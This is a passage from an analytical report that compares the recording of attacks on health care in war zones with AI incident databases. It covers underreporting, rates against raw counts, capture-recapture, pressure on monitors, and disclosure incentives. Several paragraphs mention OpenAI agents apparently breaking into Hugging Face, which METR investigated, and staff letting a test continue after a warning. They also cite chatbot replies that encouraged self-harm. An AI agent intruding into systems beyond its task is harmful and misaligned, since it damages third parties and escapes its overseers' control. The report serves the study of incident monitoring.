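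They found 127 attacks. International Medical Corps had reports of 72, and people mentioned 47 in interviews. Insecurity Insight had 13 and the radio station had five. Only 13 percent of the attacks appeared in more than one source. The most common kinds were theft, threats and looting, which newspapers rarely cover, but the total also includes 13 cases of murder.

Insecurity Insight had recorded about 10 percent of these attacks, half its estimated share of the publicly reported attacks in 2017. The periods and places differ, but one would expect a lower share if many attacks never reach any public source. The figure of 127 is also uncertain. The researchers included every attack that at least one source mentioned, and they held the interviews between 2022 and 2023, when some of the events were more than five years old. If two people gave different dates for the same robbery, the total may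 include it twice.

The people who run an AI incident database could commission a similar check. They might ask staff at 50 hospitals that use the same kind of diagnostic software, in confidence, about failures in the past year, then count how many of those failures appear in any public database. The result would apply only to hospitals using that kind of software, but it would be one of the few measurements of what the databases miss.

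### Why a falling count may not mean fewer attacks

The number of attacks in a database depends on how much health care there is to attack, how dangerous it is, and how much of the violence gets recorded:

recorded attacks = open facilities × attacks per open facility × share of attacks recorded

A fall in any of these lowers the count, but only a fall in attacks per open facility means that hospitals have become safer.

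In November 2017 an armed group looted the health post at Ngoubi, in the Central African Republic, and all the staff fled. Kostandova and colleagues report that services stopped for more than a year. The area lost an estimated 1,000 or more consultations in the year after the attack. A database would have shown an improvement during that time, because nobody could rob patients or threaten nurses at a post that was closed.

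Lost funding can have the same effect without any violence. In its report on 2025, the coalition says that aid cuts disrupted health services in nearly three-quarters of conflict-affected countries and reduced some essential services by up to 70 percent. For example, a district with 100 clinics might have 40 attacks in one year. If 30 clinics remain after the cuts and there are 24 attacks in a year, the count has fallen by 40 percent but the rate has doubled, from 0.4 to 0.8 attacks per clinic.

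The third possibility is that attacks continue but reports stop, which can happen just when the violence is worst. The collectors in Syria could not safely visit sites under bombardment, and a burst of attacks could leave them with more sites than they had time to visit.

WHO recorded 338 attacks in 2014, 256 in 2015 and 302 in 2016, but said that it was missing a significant number, so these figures can't show whether 2015 was a safer year. Most of the attacks it recorded in 2016 were in Syria, so a change in access to that one country could have changed the recorded world total.

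Other evidence can make a fall more believable. The field collectors in Syria recorded no attacks in March 2016, the only such month that year. A truce had begun at the end of February, so the fall may well have been real. Checking whether the same organisations were still reporting, and whether deaths fell along with threats, also helps. Killings are harder to overlook, so if reports of threats disappear while killings continue, the monitor has probably lost its informants.

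To calculate a rate, a monitor needs a denominator, a measure of exposure such as the number of open hospitals, working staff or patients. Such figures are hard to get in a war, but a rough one can be enough. The four Syrian governorates had fewer than 200 hospitals, and 120 of the recorded attacks were on hospitals, which makes more than 0.6 attacks per hospital in a single year. If the same 120 attacks were spread over 5,000 hospitals, the risk to each would be much smaller.

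A rate per open facility can also mislead. If armed groups force the clinics most at risk to close, the rate may look low because those clinics are no longer counted. Monitors should therefore publish the number of open facilities next to the rate.

### More AI reports and a lower rate

The same arithmetic applies to AI, except that the number of users usually grows. In this invented example, a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice:

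| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 50 million |
| Users injured | 200 | 500 |
| Injuries per million users | 20 | 10 |
| Share of injuries recorded in a database | 5% | 10% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 50 |

Recorded incidents rose fivefold even though the rate of injury per user halved, because the number of users grew fivefold and journalists became twice as likely to report an injury. A journalist who saw only the last row would probably conclude that the chatbot was becoming more dangerous.

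The company should not celebrate either, because 300 more people were injured than the year before. Someone deciding whether the product is safe enough to use needs the rate, while a health service treating the injured needs the total.

Mengesha and colleagues found, for example, that reports of self-driving car crashes to the American road safety regulator rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the cars' total mileage rose much faster, from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so reported crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4.

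The crash reports are fairly complete because the law requires them, though one crash can lead to several reports. The mileage is less certain, because the researchers had to extrapolate the 2025 figure from industry totals and announcements by Waymo, the largest operator. Still, the crash rate probably did fall, since their 2025 mileage estimate would have to be about 70 percent too high to cancel out the drop.

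Few AI products have a public measure of use as good as mileage is for cars. Without one, people tend to compare companies by raw incident counts, which is unfair to those with many users and to those that are open about their failures. *The Agent Incident Registry* notes that its counts depend on who publishes. Companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible, and one independent research site supplied the largest block of cases.

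### Press reports against compulsory crash reports

With self-driving cars, researchers can also test a press-based database against a compulsory record. California requires companies that test such cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with entries in the AI Incident Database.

The database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 1 means that they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 means no linear relationship. Allowing for late press coverage raised it only to 0.20. The researchers also used each series to sort the months into their six phases of risk. The two classifications agreed in 15 percent of months, compared with about 10 percent expected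 by chance.

Some of this mismatch may come from the comparison itself. The database's series seems to include crashes outside California and some involving Tesla cars under human supervision, because the researchers describe removing these only in a later step. They also give the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but count 85. Neither problem seems large enough to change the conclusion that press reports are a poor guide to monthly crash numbers. Newspapers cover the crashes that interest readers, and seldom report minor ones such as a dented bumper in San Francisco.

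The researchers then divided the database's incidents by miles driven. The raw count was nearly flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while the rate per million miles declined. They conclude that growing use explains the number of incidents better than growing danger does. However, the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so chance could easily have produced it even if the true rate had not changed. The data therefore give no sign that the cars became more dangerous, but they are not enough to show that the cars became safer.

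The press reports were more useful to readers who knew the industry. The researchers could identify from the articles when Waymo and its rival Cruise began driving in California and when Cruise withdrew, and these dates help to explain changes in the total risk. The researchers already knew this history, so a new technology would be a harder test.

Their other case, deepfakes, has no compulsory record. They took 296 incidents from the database, dating from March 2017 to September 2025. As a proxy for the number of users, they counted the stars (a kind of public bookmark) that eight deepfake programs had received on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They halved the weight of each star after 24 months. They also adjusted for how often people searched Google for "deepfake".

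The adjusted figures rose abruptly in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The raw counts did not surge until 2023, so the adjustment could in principle have given about a year's warning. The result held under several changes to the settings, including a shorter life for each star.

But changing the settings does not test whether stars are a good measure of use. Stars show what interests programmers. Neither someone who makes a fake nude image with a phone app nor a criminal who buys a ready-made service adds any. If such use grew faster than the number of stars, the adjusted figures would rise even if each deepfake tool became no more harmful. Abraham and colleagues accept that their results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the risk from each use.

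*The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) goes further and rejects the AI Incident Database as a measure of volume, because inclusion depends on curation rather than on how often incidents happen. It uses the database only to confirm particular cases, which is the safer practice for deepfakes until somebody finds a better denominator.

### How much AI harm goes unrecorded

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an incident and a database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record, and pass the record on. The database then has to pick up the record, and the incident has to fit the database's definition. If half of the incidents that reached each filter passed it, only one in 64 would end up in the database.

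The real proportions vary widely with the kind of harm. A shocking reply from an American chatbot may pass every filter in a day, but if a credit-scoring system penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, the lender may replace it before anyone describes the pattern.

Their most ambitious estimate concerns American users who talked to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. It combines several figures:

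1. They used published user numbers and web traffic to estimate how many Americans used any chatbot each week, from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They applied a figure from OpenAI, which found signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in the conversations of about 0.15 percent of its weekly users. This gave roughly 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
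3. They used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the chatbot's replies were unsatisfactory. The share fell from about 60 percent until July 2025 to 8 percent by the end of that year.

The resulting estimate is that chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The AI Incident Database had six cases involving individual people for 2025. These figures are not directly comparable, because the estimate counts bad replies, which may do no harm, while the database mostly contains cases where somebody was hurt.

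The estimate of 4 million is probably too high even as a count of bad replies. OpenAI's percentages come from tests on deliberately challenging conversations, but the researchers applied them to all conversations on the subject. They also assumed that other companies' chatbots did as well as ChatGPT. The trend is more reliable than the level, since an error that affects both years equally cancels out. On their figures, the total rose by about two-thirds while the rate per conversation fell by nearly half. After allowing for uncertainty, however, they put the probability that use grew while the rate fell at only 59 percent.

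The estimate for fraud starts from complaints to the Federal Bureau of Investigation. In 2025 the bureau received about 62,000 complaints about a kind of cryptocurrency investment scam that it associates with AI-generated media. Older surveys suggest that only 4.8 percent of fraud victims complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. If the same share of this scam's victims complained, there were about 1.24 million victims. The AI Incident Database had 21 matching entries for that year, though some covered many victims.

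This estimate is weaker than the one for chatbots. The surveys date from 2005 to 2017 and cover consumer fraud in general. A person who has lost a retirement fund seems much more likely to complain than one who has paid for a useless diet pill, so multiplying by 20 could greatly exaggerate the total. Nobody knows how many of the scams used deepfakes, and only about 4,400 of the investment fraud complaints in 2025 mentioned AI. Mengesha and colleagues decline to say whether the rate of harm rose or fell, and the evidence supports that decision.

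We can therefore reasonably treat the databases' counts as minimum figures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, calls the AI Incident Database "a known floor on actual incident counts". But it also uses the database as one of four series in an index of incident growth since 2023. A minimum count can rise simply because editors search harder, as they did in Kosovo's local press. It could also fall while harm increases, if chatbot failures became so ordinary that newspapers stopped covering them.

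### Why capture-recapture would fail for AI databases

Because several AI databases cover the same period, capture-recapture might turn these minimum figures into estimates of the totals. However, Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. An invented example shows how this overlap would affect the estimate.

Suppose AI causes 1,000 incidents in a year, and the press reports 200 of them. One database records 120 of those 200 and another records 100. If the two selections are independent, about 60 incidents will appear in both. Chapman's formula then gives an estimated total of 199, with an interval from 177 to 221. This is close to the number of incidents the press reported, but it misses the other 800, and the narrow interval makes the estimate more misleading because it looks precise.

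The actual estimate would probably be even lower. Allmendinger and colleagues note that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The same prominent incidents therefore tend to appear in every database, which inflates the overlap and lowers the estimate. Duplicates and general articles in the OECD monitor would raise the estimate, because they lengthen its list without adding matches, and nobody could tell from the result which error was larger.

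Capture-recapture would be more useful with lists that find incidents by different routes, such as press reports, confidential complaints and compulsory reports from companies. Even these lists would not be independent, because a newspaper article can prompt a company to file a report, and a lawsuit can prompt an article. With three or more lists, statisticians can partly correct for such links by checking whether two lists share more incidents than their overlap with the third would suggest. They still cannot correct for incidents that no list could pick up, such as those a company never notices.

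Researchers who combine databases could at least keep the information needed to estimate how many incidents are missing from all of them. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 AI incidents involving children and removed the duplicates. They report that 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. These numbers add up to the total, so the breakdown gives each incident only one source, even if two or three databases held it. A column listing every database that held each incident would have shown the overlap with little extra work.

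For harms that are very common or very private, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies themselves instead of incident databases. A survey could ask a random sample of adults whether a chatbot had given them dangerous advice in the past year and whether they had told anyone. The second answer would give a direct estimate of the share that goes unreported, without needing two lists. The survey would still miss people who died or did not realise the advice was dangerous.

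## Political and commercial pressure on the monitor

Monitors sometimes leave out incidents because they depend on someone who would rather those incidents went unrecorded. WHO's country offices need the goodwill of health ministries, independent groups need donors and permission to work, and people who investigate AI incidents often need the developer's records. This pressure is hard to prove, because a country office that quietly drops a report leaves nothing for outsiders to find. Researchers mostly have to compare what one monitor recorded with what others found in the same place.

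### The country office's two jobs

A WHO country office works with the national health ministry on vaccination, disease control and medical supplies. The same office collects reports for the SSA, and the WHO representative, who also deals with the ministry, must approve each report before it is published. If the army has shelled a clinic and a measles campaign is a week away, the representative has to decide whether to publish a report that could anger the government.

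Meier and colleagues interviewed people from across the humanitarian field about the SSA. They describe a concern that representatives must keep good relations with the ministry "above all else", because WHO's other programmes depend on those relations. They also recommend that senior WHO officials defend the data when member states challenge it, which suggests that some states do. However, they don't quote any interviewees or say how many raised each point, and they describe no specific report that an office held back. The interviews are good evidence that people close to the system see a conflict of interest, but they don't show how often it changes the data.

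They also mention a "precipitous drop" in the SSA's data in 2020, which they think damaged its credibility. WHO gives 343 confirmed attacks for 2020 and 832 for 2021. Insecurity Insight's total moved well ahead of the SSA's in 2020, so the violence probably did not fall as steeply as the SSA's count did.

Political pressure is only one possible reason for the drop. The COVID-19 pandemic began that year, and country offices had other urgent work. The recovery in 2021 came partly from a new conflict. According to Global Health NOW's *Strengthen Monitoring of Attacks on Health Care to Uphold Public Health* (2021), there had been at least 695 attacks worldwide by October of that year, including 260 in Myanmar, where the army had seized power in February.

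### Tigray and Ukraine

Haar and Sirkin found that two years into the war in Tigray, the SSA still listed no attacks there. It omitted even the killing of three MSF workers in June 2021, although a New York Times investigation had reported that soldiers executed them. The 75 incidents that Insecurity Insight recorded in Ethiopia were only a small sample of the attacks. The Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition identified 55 incidents in 2021, while Ethiopian authorities and aid agencies reported thousands of looted or destroyed health facilities without saying where they were or what had happened at each.

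WHO's representative in Ethiopia had reason to be careful. In 2021 the government expelled seven senior UN officials, whom it accused of meddling, and suspended the work of MSF's Dutch section for three months. In January 2022 it asked WHO to investigate Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, a former Ethiopian health minister from Tigray who had condemned the blockade of the region. These events don't prove that the health ministry kept any attack out of the SSA, and WHO's own explanation was that informants feared retribution.

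Ukraine's health ministry wanted the attacks on record. According to Haar and Sirkin, the local WHO team drew up a plan, brought in extra staff, set up a verification system and worked closely with headquarters. The Director-General could then condemn attacks soon after they happened, which Haar and Sirkin call virtually unprecedented. By 29 June 2022, WHO had recorded 490 confirmed attacks worldwide that year, 339 of them in Ukraine. By August 2026 it had verified more than 3,000 attacks in Ukraine, according to CTV News.

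A hostile government makes gaps in the SSA's data more likely, but not certain. The SSA worked better in Ukraine, where a foreign army did the shelling, than in Tigray, where the government's own army did. But Ukraine also had working telephones, many journalists and generous donors, while the authorities cut off Tigray's communications for long periods. In Myanmar, WHO published reports of 183 attacks in the three months after the coup, even though the army that now controlled the government was the obvious suspect in many of them. The SSA's coverage also seems to depend a good deal on the particular office and its informants.

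### Ethiopia's record since 2022

Ethiopia was still missing from the SSA when researchers checked the dashboard in May 2026, according to *Stolen, Broken, Destroyed* (2026), which Physicians for Human Rights wrote with an organisation that documents abuses in the Horn of Africa. *Supporting Healthcare Workers on the Frontline of Conflicts* counts 16 countries and territories with attacks recorded in the SSA in the first ten months of 2025, and Ethiopia is not among the 15 it names.

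Violence against health care in Ethiopia continued. Insecurity Insight's *Violence Against Health Care in Conflict* (2026) reports 17 incidents in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 69 in 2025. Using the same organisation's data, Physicians for Human Rights counts 89 incidents between January 2025 and April 2026, in which 23 health workers died and the authorities or armed groups arrested 76. The sources most often blamed the national army (48 incidents), followed by the police (11).

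Physicians for Human Rights attributes Ethiopia's absence to a lack of resources for tracking and verifying attacks. That may be right, but it cites a 2022 letter in *The Lancet* and the dashboard itself, which are weak evidence of WHO's reasons in 2026. Others did collect evidence in the country. In 2024 the two organisations behind the report surveyed 602 health workers, of whom 57 percent had experienced an armed takeover of their health facility since the war began. The survey does not show how many attacks there were, because the respondents came from only 40 facilities, mostly in Tigray, and many were probably describing the same events. But it does show that researchers could ask about attacks if they kept the facilities' names secret.

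WHO also publicly condemned at least one Ethiopian attack, the killing of three health workers in the Amhara region, according to the headline of an Addis Standard article of 9 April 2026 cited in the report. A month later, the SSA still did not cover Ethiopia. A complete refusal by WHO to mention such attacks therefore does not explain the country's absence from the database.

Events in 2025 show how awkward the country office's position can be. Health workers went on strike in May over pay and working conditions, and Insecurity Insight recorded at least 70 arrests in 21 incidents. On 15 May the health ministry endorsed the crackdown and told security forces to "put aside their patience". If WHO's office had entered those arrests in the SSA, it would have published a record of actions that its main partner in the country had publicly encouraged.

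### WHO's case for caution

WHO has serious reasons for being careful, and some are better than others. The first is safety. WHO says it protects the confidentiality of its sources and tries to prevent further harm to survivors. Meier and colleagues add that the work can endanger WHO's own staff. This is a good reason to withhold names and places. It is a weaker reason to leave out an attack altogether, because published SSA entries contain so little detail. (In a country with few attacks, a date might still be enough to identify the clinic.)

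A second reason for silence is to protect access. If the government expels WHO's staff or holds up their visas, children may miss vaccinations, and that harm could easily outweigh the benefit of one more database entry. The 2021 expulsions from Ethiopia show that the risk was real there. But this argument supports taking the decision away from the country office at least as much as it supports silence, because a representative who has no power to stop publication can truthfully tell the minister so.

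WHO also appeals to its mandate. It describes its aim as raising awareness to prevent attacks. Global Issues' *An attack on healthcare every six hours* (2026) reports that WHO's humanitarian director, Altaf Musani, said in August 2026 that WHO had neither the mandate nor the expertise to hold warring parties to account. That may explain why the SSA does not name perpetrators, but it cannot explain why the SSA leaves out a whole country, since the 2012 resolution asked WHO to lead in developing ways to collect and publish such data.

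### The Saudi-led coalition and the UN list

Governments rarely pressure the UN in public over what it records, but in June 2016 the Secretary-General described one such case. His annual report to the Security Council on children and armed conflict has an annex that lists armies and armed groups that commit grave violations against children, including attacks on schools and hospitals. On 2 June the annex named the Saudi-led coalition, which was bombing Yemen. The report held the coalition responsible for about 60 percent of the recorded child casualties there in 2015.

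Saudi Arabia and its allies objected strongly. On 6 June the UN announced that it was removing the coalition from the list until the UN and the coalition had reviewed the cases together. Saudi Arabia's ambassador called the removal final.

Three days later the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, told reporters that the decision was one of the hardest he had made. He said it had been suggested to him that countries would stop funding many UN programmes, and he had to consider the millions of other children who would suffer if they did. He also said that member states should not exert undue pressure, and that the content of the report would not change. Saudi Arabia denied making threats.

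Ban's reasoning resembled the argument for protecting WHO's access. He weighed keeping the coalition on the list against preserving aid for children in places such as South Sudan and the Palestinian territories, and his choice was not clearly wrong. But it showed other governments that threatening to withdraw funding could work. His successor put the coalition back on the list in 2017, in a new section for parties that were taking steps to protect children, and removed it again in 2020.

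The case differs from the SSA's because the annex exists to name culprits, which WHO avoids, but two details are still useful to anyone designing a monitor. The pressure removed the label but not the investigators' figures, probably because a separate team had already verified and published them. The pressure also succeeded at the top of the organisation, where one person was responsible for both the list and fundraising. Sending a disputed report from a country office to headquarters does not help if headquarters has more to lose.

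### What independent monitors risk

Groups outside the UN can publish without a health ministry's approval, but they depend on donors. According to Haar and Sirkin, governments pay for all of the SSA and part of the coalition's database. A donor government may have troops in a war that the database covers, or sell weapons to one side. Donors can also stop funding a monitor because it is too timid. Haar and Sirkin report that some states stopped funding the SSA after losing confidence in it. They also report that an expert review WHO agreed to in late 2021 had not happened a year later.

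Campaigning is another source of bias. The coalition demands accountability for perpetrators, and high numbers help it get attention, so a sceptical government could reasonably ask whether this influences the count. The published data are somewhat reassuring. The coalition recorded fewer attacks than WHO in Ukraine, where it could have exaggerated with little risk. Its figures for Ethiopia include attacks by both the army and the militias fighting it. Of the 69 incidents it recorded there in 2025, 25 were connected with political protests and 44 with armed conflict, so the rise from 62 the year before may not mean that the war had become more dangerous for health workers.

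The SSA's critics also have connections. Sirkin used to be policy director at Physicians for Human Rights, which keeps its own records of attacks and has views on how to publish them. Spain, one of the five states that drafted Resolution 2286, supported the publication of her study with Haar. These connections do not make their findings wrong, and the absence of Tigray from the SSA is easy to check. But someone with no part in either system should carry out the evaluation that WHO postponed.

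Independence does not guarantee access either. The suspension of MSF's Dutch section shows that a government can punish a private organisation as easily as a UN agency. Researchers surveying Ethiopian health workers could not reach western Tigray or some areas of Amhara. Individuals can face much worse. In 2012, Syrian police detained Houssam al-Nahhas, a medical student in Aleppo, for 16 days and tortured him. He told WHO that they wanted to know whom he had treated and who worked with him.

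### Developers that hold the records

AI developers can control investigators' access to evidence in a way that armies seldom can with monitors of attacks on health care. Insecurity Insight can record an air strike without asking the air force for anything. But an investigator who wants to know why an AI agent broke into a company usually needs the developer's logs, and the developer can set conditions on their use, as OpenAI did when METR examined the Hugging Face attack.

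The nearest equivalent in war is an army's investigation of itself. After an American aircraft destroyed MSF's hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the US military investigated, concluded that the crew had made a mistake, and published a long, partly censored report. It disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. MSF wanted an inquiry by an international fact-finding commission, but the American and Afghan governments never gave the consent this required. The military's report contained details that no outsider could have obtained, but MSF had no way to check what it left out.

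Money is a further problem, because developers are among the few organisations with both the funds and the need for outside tests of advanced models. In December 2024 the research group Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark on which a new OpenAI model had just done well. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. Nobody has shown that the funding changed a score, but until the disclosure readers could not take it into account.

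Free access to models is also valuable to evaluators, so a small research group that receives it has something to lose even if it takes no money from the developer. The developer does not need to threaten the group, because the group knows that the company can choose a different evaluator for its next model.

Employees see far more than outside evaluators, but a company can restrict what its employees say. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the promise. Such a clause can keep people quiet even if nobody enforces it, because a person with most of their savings in company stock will probably say nothing. Journalists then have no dispute to discover.

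California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers. This is an improvement, but Wei and Heim cite research showing that people fear identification even when a reporting system is anonymous. That fear is often reasonable, because if only four people knew about a failed safety test, the company can work out who reported it without a name.

### Regulators that also promote the industry

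A government agency's own goals can discourage it from collecting incident reports. Wei and Heim point out that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports because a large number of incidents makes them look bad. An agency that must also help its industry grow has a second reason to avoid asking. The US Federal Aviation Administration had this conflict for decades because the law required it to promote air travel as well as regulate it. Congress removed the promotion duty in 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida.

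Several AI authorities have a similar combination of tasks. The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and also supports the development and use of AI in Europe. In the United States, NIST has begun work on guidance for AI incidents, and its official mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness. There is no public evidence that either has suppressed an incident report, but the AI Office is still new to the task and NIST does not regulate companies. The comparison with WHO suggests that persistent understaffing is a more likely problem than an open refusal to publish.

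Governments sometimes take legal action against companies that benefit their economies. California has taken OpenAI to court even though the company has its headquarters there and brings the state jobs and tax revenue.

### Whether disclosure leads to lawsuits

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit came less than three months after METR published its findings, so lawyers at other AI companies could easily conclude that OpenAI was sued because it had opened its records to outsiders.

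To show that an attack was foreseeable, a claimant needs evidence of what the company knew beforehand. OpenAI's own technical report provided some by disclosing that staff had looked into an early warning and let the test continue. A cautious lawyer would have advised against publishing that detail.

But disclosure may not have caused the suit. Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI connected it with its own agents, and specialists might eventually have traced the attack without OpenAI's help. California can also use the courts to demand internal records, even if a company has not published them. Measuring the effect of disclosure would require comparing incidents that companies disclosed with similar ones that they hid, and the hidden ones are hard to find.

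Some people argue that liability makes companies more open, not less. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn customers of a danger it knows about, and courts tend to punish concealment heavily. The robotaxi company Cruise is an example from AI. In October 2023, one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian along the road after another driver had knocked her into its path. Cruise left the dragging out of its early accounts to regulators. California suspended its permits, partly for misrepresentation, and Cruise later paid $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. The crash would have hurt Cruise anyway, but hiding part of it made the consequences considerably worse.

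In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that new claims had fallen from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no comparison group, and claims were also falling elsewhere in the state, so the programme may explain only part of the drop, but disclosure did not lead to a surge in lawsuits. AI companies that disclose faults may face more lawsuits, because an injured patient usually knows that something went wrong, while a notice about a faulty chatbot could alert thousands of people who had not noticed a problem.

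Both arguments can be right, because they concern different penalties. Damages for the harm itself give a company a reason to keep quiet, and penalties for concealment give it a reason to speak. The balance depends on how likely outsiders are to find out. In an invented example, an incident will cost a company 10 million dollars in damages if anybody learns of it. If the company hides the incident, it pays only if it is caught, but then it pays a penalty as well:

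expected cost of hiding = chance of discovery × (damages + penalty)

New York's maximum penalty for a first failure to report is 1 million dollars. At that level, hiding the incident is cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above 91 percent. With a penalty of 40 million dollars, disclosure becomes cheaper once the chance exceeds 20 percent. The calculation leaves out reputation and conscience, which also matter. It also treats the penalty as a fine, whereas Cruise lost its permission to operate, which was worth far more. Chatbot companies don't have a comparable permit that could be revoked.

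Companies in other industries seem to disclose what the law clearly requires, and often not much more. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari (2023), which found that American laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10 percent on average. But where a law exempted encrypted data, companies did not report thefts even if the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this gap, complaints related to data breaches fell by about 13 percent. When rules about which safety documents to hand over were vague, car manufacturers denied that defects existed or gave investigators confusing answers.

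### Protecting an AI monitor from pressure

The easiest protection is to agree on publication rules before anybody knows the findings. A contract with an outside investigator could list the few things the developer may remove, such as passwords or customers' personal data, and give the developer two weeks to request removals. The investigators would mark each removal in the published text. WHO could similarly set a deadline for country offices to object to a report, and publish the number of objections for each country every year. These rules would still need somebody to enforce them. The UN had criteria for its list in 2016, but the Secretary-General could still set the result aside.

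It therefore helps if the person who clears a report has nothing to gain from stopping it. Haar and Sirkin propose an independent body to oversee the SSA. American aviation went further with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary programme that NASA runs for the FAA. NASA has no power over airlines, and Wei and Heim credit this arrangement with much of the trust that has brought in more than two million reports.

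The same idea worked much less well on the railways. NASA also runs a confidential system for reporting close calls on trains, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. A neutral host is not enough if companies can decline to take part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be as cooperative as airlines, because the developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. An independent office would therefore need a legal right to the records of serious incidents.

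Protection for people who report incidents should cover their reports as well as their jobs. The aviation system shields senders from most punishment and strips identifying details from their reports. American law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of civil suits for damages, although claimants can still use the underlying facts. An AI law could copy this distinction by barring the use of a company's incident report as evidence against it while still allowing the use of its logs. The company would then gain nothing by writing a less candid report. Victims' lawyers may object that companies have not earned this protection. It should probably be limited to reports that arrive on time and prove complete.

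Anonymity also has a drawback, because investigators cannot ask follow-up questions of someone they cannot reach. Confidential reporting, in which only a trusted office knows who made the report, seems better for complicated AI incidents.

Mixed funding would make it harder for any one donor to threaten a monitor. A group that gets a tenth of its income from each of ten sources can afford to lose one, provided the others do not share the same grievance. The SSA had many backers in principle, but all were governments, which could share a grievance. An AI monitor could combine public money, foundation grants and a compulsory levy on developers, with a separate board choosing which evaluator examines which company. It should disclose any free model access and computing credits it receives, as well as cash, with at least a rough estimate of their value.

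If only one of these protections could be adopted, a second source of information would be the best choice. WHO's silence on Tigray became obvious because Insecurity Insight had found incidents in Ethiopia by other means. A second source also makes hidden incidents more likely to be discovered, which gives companies more reason to be honest. But it has to rely on different people from the first. The 89 Ethiopian incidents in the report by Physicians for Human Rights come from Insecurity Insight, so the two organisations provide a single count, whereas the survey of health workers is separate evidence. For AI, the second source could be the company that was attacked, a cloud provider with its own logs, or an employee. Some incidents inside a laboratory will have no outside witness, and those require a right to inspect the records.

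A monitor that cannot resist political or commercial pressure can still disclose the gaps this leaves in its data. In August 2022 the SSA's dashboard listed 37 countries and territories with no reported attacks, although Haar and Sirkin knew of evidence of attacks in several of them. They asked WHO to make clear where it was collecting data. Similarly, an AI incident database could mark companies that share no incident data as "not monitored", so that readers don't assume an empty record means there were no incidents.

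## Publishing records, naming those responsible and acting on them

The Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition publishes much more detail than WHO about the attacks it records, which makes its data easier to check and more useful to people who work near the fighting. But ten years of published records have done little to change how armies behave, because a record has an effect only if somebody with power acts on it. The new AI laws keep most incident reports secret, and California will tell the public less about each AI incident than WHO does about each attack on a hospital.

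### What WHO and the coalition publish

Meier and colleagues list which details WHO publishes in its surveillance system, the SSA, and which it withholds. Haar and Sirkin compare the SSA's public entries with the coalition's.

| Detail | SSA | SHCC dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Country | Town or district, often with coordinates |
| Facility | Type of facility | Name, where known |
| What happened | Type of attack | Type of attack and a short description |
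| Casualties | Totals | Health workers by sex, job and employer, where known |
| Source | Withheld | Links to public sources in a regular news brief |
| Alleged perpetrator | None | Category, and the name that the source gives |

A short description of an incident can prevent a misunderstanding. Haar and Sirkin quote a coalition entry about gunmen who attacked a polio vaccination team. The vaccinators were unharmed, but a passer-by died. In the SSA, the same event might appear as an attack with individual weapons and one death, and many readers would assume that a vaccinator had died.

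WHO says it withholds details because of security, safety and the difficulty of verification. Meier and colleagues add that WHO does not consistently collect or check these details, so releasing its files would not produce a complete database. WHO also withholds information about what anyone did after an attack to restore services and support the victims, so a donor reading the public entry can't tell whether a bombed clinic has reopened or still needs help.

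Insecurity Insight posts spreadsheets on a public website for humanitarian data and hides exact locations in some countries for safety. The public files reportedly leave out incidents shared by INSO, the aid agencies' security monitor, at INSO's request. If so, the files contain fewer attacks than the coalition's annual report. Leaving those incidents out seems acceptable in exchange for INSO's help, provided the coalition says how many are missing.

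### Whether to name the attacker

WHO says it has no mandate to identify perpetrators. Haar and Sirkin think identifying them is essential for protection as well as justice. An aid agency that wants safe passage for its ambulances has to know which side's commander to call.

Attribution also reveals patterns that totals don't show. *A Decade of Failure* (Amon and Haar, 2026) reports that state forces carried out more than half of the attacks in 2025. It also links over three-quarters of drone attacks on health care in Sudan to the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with the army. Amon and Haar chair the coalition and want prosecutions, so they are not neutral, but nobody could attempt these calculations with the SSA's public data.

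WHO's silence about who carried out an attack can look strange when the perpetrator is widely known. In March 2022, Russia bombed a maternity hospital in Mariupol, Ukraine, but the SSA does not list a perpetrator. Two months later, at the World Health Assembly, WHO's member states passed a resolution on the health emergency "stemming from the Russian Federation's aggression".

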